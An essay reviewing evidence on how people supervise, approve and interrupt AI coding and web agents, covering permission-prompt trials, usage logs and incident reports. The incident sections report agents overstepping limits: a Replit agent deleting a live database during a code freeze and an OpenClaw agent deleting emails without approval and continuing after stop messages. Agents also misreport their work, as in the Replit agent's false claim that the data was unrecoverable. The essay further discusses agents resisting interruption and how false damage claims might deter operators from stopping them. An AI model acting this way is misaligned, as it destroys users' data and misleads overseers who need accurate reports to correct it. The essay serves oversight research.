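Anthropic ran the largest trial before it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and answered the agent's permission prompts as they went. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what behaviour the study was measuring.

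Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. The model that reviews actions in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Habituation would produce this drop. But Anthropic does not say that it chose the moment of the swap at random, so the drop could also arise if careless testers approved prompts faster and so got through more of them.

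Repetition within the session can't explain most of the failures, because about 83 per cent of testers approved the command even near the start. The students in the three-week phone experiment did far better at first, but they knew which permissions to reject. The testers had come to write code and had no reason to expect a dangerous prompt. They may also have brought the habit of approving from other software, or assumed nothing could go badly wrong in a test environment.

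### What a person adds to an automatic check

Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. The remaining counts can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

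If either the person or the model could veto a command, together they would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6 per cent. That is six more than the model alone, a gain of about half a percentage point. If 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous, as in the earlier examples, people would have to answer about a million prompts to catch those six. At five seconds a prompt, that would take more than 1,400 hours.

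Testers were also worse at catching the dangerous commands that auto mode missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the model's, they would have caught about 16 of these 116 commands. They caught 6, a shortfall that is hard to explain by chance. Some commands were probably harder for both people and the model to recognise as dangerous.

A system stops fewer commands if a person can overrule the model than if the person only has a second veto. Testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that auto mode blocked, so if they had had the final say and answered the same way, the combined system would have stopped only 137. They might well have been more careful if the prompt had told them that an automatic check had flagged the command, but the trial didn't test that.

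In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions in one day. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. For one group of 44 people, a model let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that overstepped. This group approved 46 per cent of the overstepping actions. If the model had blocked everything it referred, it would have stopped all seven, but also three actions the user needed.

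Those participants saw 10 prompts, while another group had to allow or deny all 18 actions one by one. The group with fewer prompts blocked slightly less overreach, 54 per cent against 60 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so this is weak evidence against the idea that fewer prompts restore attention. The result suggests that cutting the number of prompts is not enough by itself.

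A third group of 35 participants set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They mostly chose to have the assistant ask first, and then approved two-thirds of the overstepping actions it asked about. Overall they blocked about 40 per cent of overstepping actions. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control.

### How far the trial's result carries

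The testers had less to lose than most operators, because they were not working on their own code and a deleted file would not have affected them. An engineer working on a live database might read more carefully, but survey evidence makes it doubtful that ownership of the work solves the problem. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 61 per cent of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who had heard of security or privacy incidents involving agents were no more careful than the rest.

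Each tester also met only one planted command, so the trial gives a fairly precise average for the group but can't distinguish between one tester in seven reading every prompt and every tester reading about one prompt in seven. A company would want to know which is true, because in the first case it could find the careful people and give them the risky work.

Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it was deciding whether to replace manual approval with its own product, and it published the trial in the announcement of that decision. Auto mode targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. If the planted commands came from those same categories, the 89 per cent figure may overstate its performance. This objection applies less to the testers' 13.6 per cent, though that figure still depends on how obvious the danger was to them. The software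 developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted on a personal blog that "confirmation fatigue is real", but pointed to the 11 per cent of commands that auto mode would have let through. Willison also wanted more independent confirmation of the company's separate claims about attacks hidden in material that an agent reads. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to production systems, even though its trial found that people reviewed commands poorly.

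People refused far more often in smaller experiments by researchers outside the company, including Yan's study. In another, reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of which broke a restriction the user had set.

| Experiment | Harmful requests per person | Harmful requests refused |
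|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary permission prompts | 1 in a whole session | 14% |
| Yan, a prompt for every action | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence spelled out | 6 of 12 | 76% |

The experiments differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but the rarity of the harmful request is a likely reason for the gap. Someone who sees an improper request every second or third time soon learns to look for them. Operators of a good agent rarely see one, so the Anthropic trial is probably the better guide to their behavior in this respect. Yan's participants also read plain descriptions of what each action would do, while the testers had to understand a command.

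Some failures that look like inattention may come from missing information. In one of Hossain and colleagues' scenarios, the user allows an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is approved and the filename looks harmless, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices. A conventional prompt doesn't show this, and participants approved 55 per cent of the improper requests they saw in that form. They approved 32.5 per cent when the screen showed the exact action, the original restriction and a log of earlier steps. When the prompt combined these facts into one statement of the consequence, they approved 24 per cent, though the difference between the last two figures might be due to chance.

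Prompts with better information took longer to read. The median decision took 16 seconds with the conventional prompt and 33 seconds with the fullest version, when people also refused a few more harmless requests. An operator who faces dozens of prompts a day might not keep spending that long on each one.

### Silent and visible failures

An operator can also approve every command correctly and still end up with bad work. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent that edited the file directly. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two because of a defect that a comment explained, and was wrong but passed the checks in the other two. The instructions said that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee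 correct code.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39 per cent. They had little trouble identifying the visible defects, but the rates for silent and visible defects can't be compared fairly. Participants couldn't hand in a task until the checks passed, so they had to deal with any visible failure in some way.

Participants' confidence barely indicated whether they had fixed a defect. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 silent defects they failed to fix. In the first round of tasks, their average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't. The researchers then showed them their results. In the second round, participants fixed 51 per cent of the defects, up from 28 per cent, but were still about as confident when they were wrong.

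In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond the compulsory check, but often it was something that would not reveal the defect. One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor asking the agent to check its work would reveal this. A test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Participants produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases, but in 5 of those they looked at it and did not understand what it meant.

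The operator who notices odd totals during a migration has already done more than most participants did, but must still work out what the totals mean. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the silent defects and the six beginners fixed 17 per cent, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Developers at work may rely on passing tests, the same weak signal the participants used. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) describes some who treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct.

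A visible failure may make people more alert for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure is based on only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds up, one correct task is enough to remove the added alertness, and an operator would be poorly prepared for a fault that follows a long run of good work.

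### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied how people supervise an agent when the problem comes from the website rather than the agent. The websites contained "dark patterns", which are interface designs that manipulate users, such as a box already ticked to share personal data. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks on these websites themselves and supervised OpenAI's web agent, Operator, on another eight. They supervised it by watching recordings, which they could pause. Letting a recording play on counted as approval, and skipping it counted as disagreement.

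Supervisors often ended a task at the first sign of something unexpected, such as the agent accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. This protected them from manipulations they had not identified. Tang and colleagues write that people were less likely to be caught by a manipulation when supervising in 14 of the 16 tasks. Their table shows this in only ten tasks, with no difference in four and the opposite result in two. Each figure is based on only about ten people.

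The agent may account for much of the supervisors' success in avoiding manipulation. When the researchers tested Operator by itself, it avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations and paused to ask the user about the other five. At least 91 per cent of supervisors avoided each of the 11. For the five where Operator had paused to ask, the figure ranged from 25 to 82 per cent, so people quite often made the wrong decision when the agent left it to them.

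While supervising the agent, several participants also looked only at the product it had picked, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." Eight described switching back and forth between the agent's written plan and the live page, and they often missed actions because the screen changed too quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had done something.

Participants' readiness to end tasks early may not mean that people would readily stop an agent in other settings, because skipping a recording had no downside for them. They lost no half-finished work, and the agent gave them no reason to hesitate.

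### Status messages and attention

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies. In the first, 12 people used an agent that operates a web browser. One participant had it order food and believed its log, which listed three items in the cart, although the browser beside the log showed only two. This is a single case, but it clearly shows an operator accepting a false status message with the contrary evidence on the same screen.

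More informative displays do not necessarily help people judge an agent's work. In the third study, another 12 people decided whether an agent's finished answers were correct, using either the ordinary log or a new display. The new display listed the task's requirements, marked each as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked each one to the evidence. Participants judged 77 per cent of answers correctly with the new display and 73 per cent with the log, which was not a meaningful difference. They seemed to find errors faster with the new display. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the log. The marks followed the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement that the agent had wrongly counted as met got a green tick.

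Warnings can reassure people in the same way. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with agents that an attacker had secretly compromised. About 9 per cent noticed a risk when the interface carried only a fixed notice, 20 per cent when a reminder stayed on the screen, and 25 per cent when an alert interrupted them. Interruptions helped most when the problem was easy to check, as with search results, and much less with a travel plan. Many of those who saw reminders or alerts but still missed the problem trusted the agent more afterwards, because they took the warnings as a sign of a careful system. An agent that warns its operator about the danger of stopping it might gain some of the same trust, even if the warning is false.

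The display also affects whether people watch the agent. In an experiment by Pu and colleagues, 16 people waited, typically for a little over a minute, while agents built small web tools or generated video clips. With the ordinary interface, participants spent 35 per cent of the waiting time away from the agent's tab. When a side panel listed decisions the agent had made and let participants discuss the work, the share fell to 13 per cent. People switched away more during video generation, when the screen showed little except a spinner, than during programming, when they could watch code accumulate.

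Some participants used the panel to intervene. One interrupted the agent after the panel pointed out a departure from the instructions, and another realised partway through that the agent was building the wrong game. With the ordinary interface, that person had understood what the agent was doing only when the result appeared. Participants also found the panel more mentally demanding. The study did not plant errors or count stops, so these examples are anecdotes, but they suggest that a status message about a specific choice gives an operator something to object to, which a spinner or a percentage does not.

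One robot experiment, *Mirror Eyes* (2025), timed how long 33 people watching a robot took to call out and stop its mistakes. It compared two designs for the robot's eyes. With the more informative design, people stopped the first mistake after 4.7 seconds on average instead of 5.5, and the second after 14.6 seconds instead of 15.8. So what a machine displays can change how soon people interrupt it, at least when they have no reason to hold back.

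### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied an AI agent's claim that stopping it will cause damage, or how urgent its messages sound, and then measured whether people stop it. This is the main gap in the evidence. Perez notes that controlled experiments have already produced AI models that resist interruption, but researchers must still rely almost entirely on inference about how supervisors respond to such a model's messages.

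Each of the closest studies lacks something essential. One of the manipulative websites in Tang and colleagues' study used false urgency, but it came from the site, not the agent. Every participant avoided it, both alone and when supervising, so it could not show whether supervision had an effect. The robot in *Mirror Eyes* made no claim about damage. Of the two earlier switch-off experiments, one gave every participant the same damage claim, and the other used a plea about fear of the dark.

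The 13.6 per cent from Anthropic's trial can't be used in place of the missing number either, because a tester who did nothing would have prevented the harm, while an operator who does nothing lets a running agent continue. A damage claim might persuade operators who were about to stop the agent to let it run. It might also have little effect if operators, like most of the testers, barely read what is on the screen.

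The experiment would not be hard to run. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) already measures how often people take over from an agent, at what point in the task, and whether they hand control back. Participants could supervise a simulated database migration in which the totals sometimes go wrong. Each would see no message, a progress report or a damage claim, chosen at random, and would lose pay both for spoiled records and for a harmful stop. If 60 per cent of people stop a faulty agent that displays no message, a study with about 173 people in each group would have a good chance of detecting a fall to 45 per cent. Anthropic recruited about six times as many people for each group.

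Some of the damage claims would have to be true. If all were false, participants who ignored every message would get the best score, and the researchers wouldn't learn whether people can tell which warnings they should obey.

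## Usage records: when people approve and interrupt coding agents

Companies that make coding agents can see how people respond to the agents in ordinary work, where the dangers aren't staged and the files are the user's own. Their logs cover far more decisions than any experiment, but they record only what people pressed, not why.

### What a 97 per cent approval rate means

In 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts. In August, Anthropic put the figure at 97 per cent. Refusals had fallen from 7 to 3 in every 100 prompts, but Anthropic doesn't explain why. Some users had switched the prompts off in the meantime, so the two figures may describe different people.

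Anthropic believes that many users approve prompts reflexively, but it concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. This makes high approval rates much weaker evidence of reflexive approval. If 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who reads every prompt and refuses only the dangerous commands would approve 99.9 per cent of prompts, almost the same as the 100 per cent for a user who approves everything unread. Judged by approval rate alone, both would look less careful than the average user.

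An automated reviewer that examines every request also approves nearly all of them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that reviews requests from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to act outside its sandbox, a restricted area of the computer. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 needed review, and the model approved 713 of them. The model is an imperfect standard, since it missed about a tenth of the test cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. But it doesn't tire, so fatigue can't explain its 99 per cent approval rate.

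People refuse about three times the share of requests that this reviewer does, although the requests in the two products cover different things. Many of people's refusals may be unrelated to danger. For example, a developer might refuse a harmless command because the agent has chosen the wrong approach. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let users reject an action without rejecting the approach, and vice versa.

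Users' own reports are more direct evidence of inattention. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about prompts, 48 per cent said they read the prompts carefully, 34 per cent skimmed them and 21 per cent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts.

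Yet 77 per cent of Salerno and colleagues' respondents also said they check more carefully when an agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If they do, approving most other prompts quickly is a sensible use of their time. But most testers in Anthropic's trial approved a planted dangerous command, which gives reason to doubt that users are as careful as they say. Companies could help settle the question by publishing log data on how long users spend on each type of command.

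Some approved work does cause harm. Anthropic had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. The figure for auto mode was 2.4 per cent. The rates across all sessions are unknown. The difference doesn't show that auto mode prevented harm, because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for work on production systems, where mistakes are more likely to be serious.

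### Why people reject plans more often than commands

Claude Code can also ask the user to approve a plan before it starts work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of these plans, so they haven't learned to accept everything the agent proposes. If they approve commands out of habit, the habit is specific to command prompts.

A plan gives people much more to disagree with than a command does, so the contrast doesn't prove that they read commands too little. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and estimated that people made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. Someone planning a database migration may care a lot about which records move first and have no opinion about the command that lists the tables. Rejecting a plan also wastes little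 work, since the agent hasn't started, and the user may only want a small revision.

Repetition could still explain part of the gap, because users see many more commands than plans. Comparing rejection rates for the first and fifth plans in a session would be one way to check. If users reject fewer plans as they see more of them, habituation becomes a more likely explanation for the low refusal rate on commands.

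### Rules that replace the prompt

By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allows certain shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) to run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5 per cent allow any shell command and another 43 per cent allow any command that starts an interpreter such as Python. If these are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. If they are shares of only those with a rule, about half did. Anthropic doesn't make clear which it means.

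A Python program can delete files, send data or run other commands, so a rule that allows all Python commands is less narrow than it looks. Anthropic treats it as essentially equivalent to a rule that allows everything. Trębacz and colleagues found that "a sizable minority" of OpenAI's internal users had rules allowing every command beginning with "python".

Other users skip the prompts altogether. Sixty-two per cent of Claude Code users have used a mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. The approval rate leaves out commands that run without a prompt, so it understates how many actions go ahead without anyone reading them, even if users read every prompt they get.

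*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that 80 (about 28 per cent) involved automatic approval. A similar share of Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, so the count alone doesn't show that skipping prompts makes damage more likely. The comparison is rough because the reports cover various agents. In 31 reports, including a few of those 80, users saw prompts that displayed a command without explaining its effect on their files.

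### How interruptions change with experience

In its February 2026 study, Anthropic measured how often users turned on full automatic approval and how often they interrupted the agent. It counted interruptions per turn, which is the work the agent does between starting and stopping.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
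| Turns that the user interrupted | About 5% | About 9% |

The first row compares users with fewer than 50 sessions and users with about 750. Anthropic concludes that experienced users let the agent work and step in when necessary, instead of checking each action beforehand. It acknowledges other explanations, such as experienced users attempting harder tasks, which need more human input. New users also started with manual approval by default, so some of the rise in automatic approval may have come only from people finding the setting.

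Longer turns could produce the same rise in interruptions even if users monitored the agent no more closely. In its study of expertise, Anthropic found that each prompt led to about 5 agent actions when the user was a novice at the task and 12 when the user was an expert. Expertise at a task isn't the same as experience with the tool, but if the same averages applied to both, new users would interrupt once per 100 actions and experienced users 0.75 times. The rate per action would have fallen by a quarter even though the rate per turn nearly doubled.

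The most experienced users were also unusually heavy users, and they may have worked differently from others from the start. The study covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by its publication in February had averaged about five a day. Anthropic would have to follow the same users over time to find out whether experience changes how people work.

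Fewer interruptions can also mean that the agent is working better. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have had less to correct. An interruption rate is therefore hard to interpret without some measure of how often the agent needed interrupting.

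### The recorded reasons for interrupting

Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. It published the five most common groups.

| Reason for interrupting | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
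| To change the requirements | 5% |

None of these groups is specifically for interruptions that prevented damage, although some of the corrections may have prevented it. Stopping a migration because records are going into the wrong table counts as a correction, as does stopping the agent over a variable name the operator dislikes. The remaining 32 per cent of interruptions fall outside the published groups.

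The second reason is important for damage claims because people evidently do stop agents that seem stuck, which is also when a notice such as "Do not interrupt: data may be lost" might make them wait. The records don't show whether any such notice was on the screen. They also don't show how many users thought about stopping a slow agent and decided against it, because a user who obeys a false damage claim leaves the same log as one who is happy with the agent's progress.

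Surveys give more direct evidence about danger. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, which surveyed 203 developers, 34 per cent said they intervened because an agent was about to run a risky or destructive command, and 65 per cent because it had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction. These are shares of developers, so someone who stopped a dangerous command once counts the same as someone who does so every week. They can't be compared with Anthropic's percentages, which are shares of interruptions.

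### Interruptions by open-source developers

Researchers outside the companies can study a smaller public record. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had chosen to log their work with coding agents. In the Claude Code sessions, about 69 per cent of the total, users interrupted 4.5 per cent of turns. The figure is limited to those sessions to allow comparison with Anthropic's study.

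The rate is close to the one Anthropic found for new users, although people who install a new logging tool are probably more enthusiastic than average. The rate also stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026. Over much of that period, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99 per cent of the committed code rose from under 20 per cent to over 50 per cent. These developers delegated more of the writing without interrupting noticeably less. But the number of projects in the collection more than tripled between April and September, so data from newcomers could have hidden a change in how often earlier users interrupted.

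Developers corrected the agent far more often after it had finished than while it was working. They pushed back after about 46 per cent of prompts, for example by reporting a bug or asking for a different approach. Correcting the agent afterwards works well when the median turn lasts 20 seconds and the user can discard the code, but it would work badly for a migration that had already overwritten customer records.

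Interruptions were also common just as the agent finished planning. Handing over a plan made up only 0.1 per cent of the agents' actions, but it was the last action in 14.7 per cent of interrupted turns. If the logs record a rejected plan as an interruption, some of these interruptions did not stop any work in progress.

The collection may miss some of the most decisive stops, those in which a developer halts an agent and abandons all its work, because that work is never committed. Also, 16 per cent of the sessions come from the code repository of Entire.io, the company that makes the logging tool.

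Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from an earlier version of the same collection. They identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 23 per cent of these, the agent had misreported its work, often by announcing success too early. Developers therefore catch some false status messages, but the study could not count those that nobody noticed.

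About 90 per cent of the episodes wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust, but did no irreversible damage. This figure is uncertain because the model that graded severity matched the experts' labels on only 64 per cent of a test sample. If the figure is roughly right, most objections in these records concern ordinary mistakes, so they are weak evidence about how people behave when an agent is about to destroy something.

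### Less oversight or a different kind

The increase in automatic approval could mean that users oversee agents less as they gain experience, or that they now monitor the agent's work instead of approving each step. Anthropic prefers the second explanation, which fits the rise in interruptions and Dhanorkar's finding that developers begin to oversee agents when they configure them and plan the work. In the survey of 203 developers, 57 per cent said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed.

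In the same survey, though, developers who granted more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. Only 20 per cent of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did. The survey therefore found no sign that developers who gave their agents more freedom had replaced close review with other checks, although it relies on people's own accounts and may have missed informal monitoring.

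Each explanation could be true of some users. Some experienced users may watch closely and interrupt often, while others turn on automatic approval and stop watching. Anthropic's published averages would look the same in either case. Anthropic could clarify this by reporting how often users interrupt fully auto-approved sessions, and whether that rate rises as the same people gain experience.

More informative data would connect interruptions to the agent's mistakes. The table shows what each explanation predicts for tasks of similar difficulty.

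| Measurement as users gain experience | If oversight erodes | If oversight moves to monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Share of serious mistakes that users interrupt | Falls | Holds steady or rises |
| Time from a mistake to the interruption | Grows | Stays the same or shrinks |
| Interruptions per hour of automatically approved work | Falls | Rises |
| Serious damage per 1,000 tasks | Rises | Holds steady or falls |

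Even these measurements would miss users who considered stopping an agent but let it continue. Companies could ask a random sample of users, just after an interruption and during uninterrupted work, whether they had thought about stopping the agent and why they did or didn't stop it. If the log also kept the messages on the screen at that moment, researchers could see how often a damage claim had changed someone's mind.

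## Incident reports: machines stopped late, or not at all

Logs rarely preserve the words on a user's screen, but people whose agents have just destroyed something sometimes post screenshots. Reports based on those posts can show what an agent claimed, what the person did next and whether the claim was true.

### A false claim that the data was gone

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit on a project under a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes. The agent deleted the live database anyway, wiping out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune reported.

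Replit has a rollback feature that returns a project to an earlier saved state. When Lemkin tried to undo the deletion, the agent replied that rollback did not work for databases and that it had destroyed every version of the data. Lemkin later posted that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work", according to a report in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI.

Lemkin seems to have believed the agent at first. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*, the false claim delayed the recovery. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim. He could have checked it at the time, because Replit's documentation stated that a rollback also reverses database changes, as the technology news site The Stack pointed out. The Stack also noted that Lemkin did not publish all his prompts, so outsiders can't reconstruct how the agent came to make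 the claim. The agent attributed the deletion to panic, but a model generates such explanations after the event, so they are weak evidence of the cause.

The false claim was that the damage couldn't be undone, not that stopping the agent would cause damage. Lemkin learned of the deletion only after it was complete, too late to interrupt it. But both kinds of claim can come from the same mistake. An agent that wrongly believes a database can't undo changes could easily tell its operator not to interrupt a migration.

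Lemkin discovered the error only because he tried the rollback. If he had believed the agent, the incident would probably have been recorded as a permanent loss. Other reports of permanent loss may also be based on untested claims.

A false claim that data cannot be recovered can become true if the customer believes it for too long. Replit now offers separate ways to recover development and production databases. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, customers on its Core plan can restore a production database to any point in the previous seven days, so a customer who believed for eight days that the data was gone would have lost the chance to get it back. An agent might also say correctly that the rollback feature for development databases does not cover production, and the customer might wrongly conclude that nothing else will work.

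The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that in April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and all the backups of PocketOS, a rental management platform, in nine seconds. The deletion was followed by a 30-hour outage. Even an alert operator with a perfect stop button would have had little chance to read a message, judge it and react in that time.

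### Stop messages that did not stop the agent

Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. She told it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to take no action until she approved. In February 2026, it began deleting emails without approval. Yue had enough time to react, but the messages she sent had no effect.

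Yue was away from the computer running the agent and could reach the agent only by messaging it from her phone. Willison (2026) reproduced a screenshot of the exchange, in which the agent listed the commands it was running. One included a note describing a "nuclear option" that would trash every email in the inbox from before a certain date, except those on a list to keep. Yue asked what was going on and told the agent to stop. It carried on until she ran to the computer, a Mac mini, and killed all the processes on it, as she later told the agent in a message quoted by IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

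The deletions continued because Yue did not have a control that worked from where she was, not because of habituation or learned deference. She read the agent's status messages, which accurately displayed the destructive commands, so she understood the danger and tried repeatedly to stop the agent.

The reports don't establish why the typed messages failed. They may have waited in a queue while the agent worked, as they can in Claude Code, or the model may have received them and continued regardless. According to longform.social's *AI doesn’t think like a human* (2026), some readers of Yue's posts pointed out that she had typed ordinary English instead of a dedicated command such as "/stop". That command might have worked from the phone, but nobody appears to have tested it under the same conditions. If it would have worked, part of the problem was that even an expert did not think of the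 right command in an emergency.

Habit did play a part earlier. Yue wrote that she had become overconfident because the same arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that the program had to compact the conversation, replacing older material with a shorter version so that the model could keep working. Yue said that her instruction to wait for approval was lost in the process. The test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so weeks of good results there had given her no information about this risk.

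Almost everything known about the case comes from Yue's posts and screenshots. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails, while Yue wrote that it was deleting them. This discrepancy makes it unclear how much damage the agent did, but doesn't affect the evidence that her first attempts to stop it failed.

The case also suggests that usage records could mislead researchers. A log that counted only successful interruptions would record that Yue stopped the agent once, late, and researchers might conclude that she had been inattentive or reluctant to act. Wang and colleagues classified 695 incidents involving agents and separated cases in which nobody intervened in time from cases in which an intervention or handover failed, because people in the two kinds of cases had different options.

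### A stop button that nobody pressed

An escalator contains no AI, but it is one of the easiest machines to stop. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. The moving steps caught his clothing, which tightened around his neck. Braddish reports in *Escalator accident* that more than a dozen people walked past. Perez adds that two people pulled at McCluskey briefly and moved on, but nobody pressed the marked stop button. The escalator ran for more than twenty minutes until a transit employee stopped it. McCluskey died ten days later.

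The riders had a working red stop button nearby, and the transit authority said afterwards that anyone can press the button to stop an escalator in an emergency. Somebody called the emergency number after about 18 minutes, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe*, so at least one person recognised the emergency before the escalator stopped.

No message urged the riders to leave the escalator running, so their failure to act is not evidence of learned deference. Their reasons are unknown. Some may not have realised that McCluskey was in danger or known where the button was. The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) advises riders to look for the buttons as they approach. People may also have learned to leave emergency controls alone because misusing one can lead to a fine in some places, such as London.

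The two people who pulled at McCluskey are the most informative example because they evidently wanted to help, yet they tried to free him while the machine holding him kept moving. Someone can notice harm, care about it and act quickly without thinking of the stop control. An operator who starts repairing damaged records before stopping the agent makes a similar mistake.

In July 2026, the same escalator caught another rider's clothing. This time the person ahead pressed the emergency stop, as WHDH's *new video shows escalator injury at davis square t station* (2026) reports, and the rider escaped with a hand injury. Perez estimates the delay at no more than about two minutes. After McCluskey's death, which was widely publicized, the transit authority had run a campaign reminding people to use the buttons. The publicity or the campaign could explain the different outcome, but so could the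 presence of an alert person a few steps away, and two accidents are too few to tell which explanation is right.

Trained people also sometimes fail to stop when rules require it. Airline rules require pilots to abandon a landing and go around if their approach to the runway is unstable. Perez cites a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation report which found that pilots do so in only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches. This is stronger evidence than a single accident because it includes approaches that ended well. Pilots who continue usually come to no harm, like operators who ignore alarms that are mostly false, so they may come to think the rule is overcautious.

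### How often somebody stops a harmful AI system

Perez looked for a wider pattern in a May 2026 copy of the AI Incident Database, which contained 1,480 incidents. Perez developed the coding rules on 80 of them, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, code the other 1,400 independently. The models recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether it could have been stopped. Perez settled their disagreements by rules fixed before resolving the full set, and personally decided the disputed cases about autonomous systems or physical harm. Perez left 187 incidents out of the analysis because AI was incidental to the harm.

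Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, or about 80 per cent. The next table groups the incidents by how autonomous the system was. An assistive system helps a person decide, while an agentic one pursues a goal over several steps with little supervision. Most of the figures, including the stop rates, come from Perez, and the counts of unused stops were calculated by subtraction.

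| Type of system | Incidents | Stopped | Stop available but not used | Stop possible but missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 883 | 155 (17.6%) | 190 | 538 |
| Assistive | 210 | 48 (22.9%) | 103 | 59 |
| Agentic | 120 | 38 (31.7%) | 47 | 35 |
| Total | 1,213 | 241 (19.9%) | 340 | 632 |

Systems with more autonomy were more likely to be stopped, even when Perez controlled for the type of harm. This may be because institutions are warier of them or because they are more dangerous, but the data can't show which.

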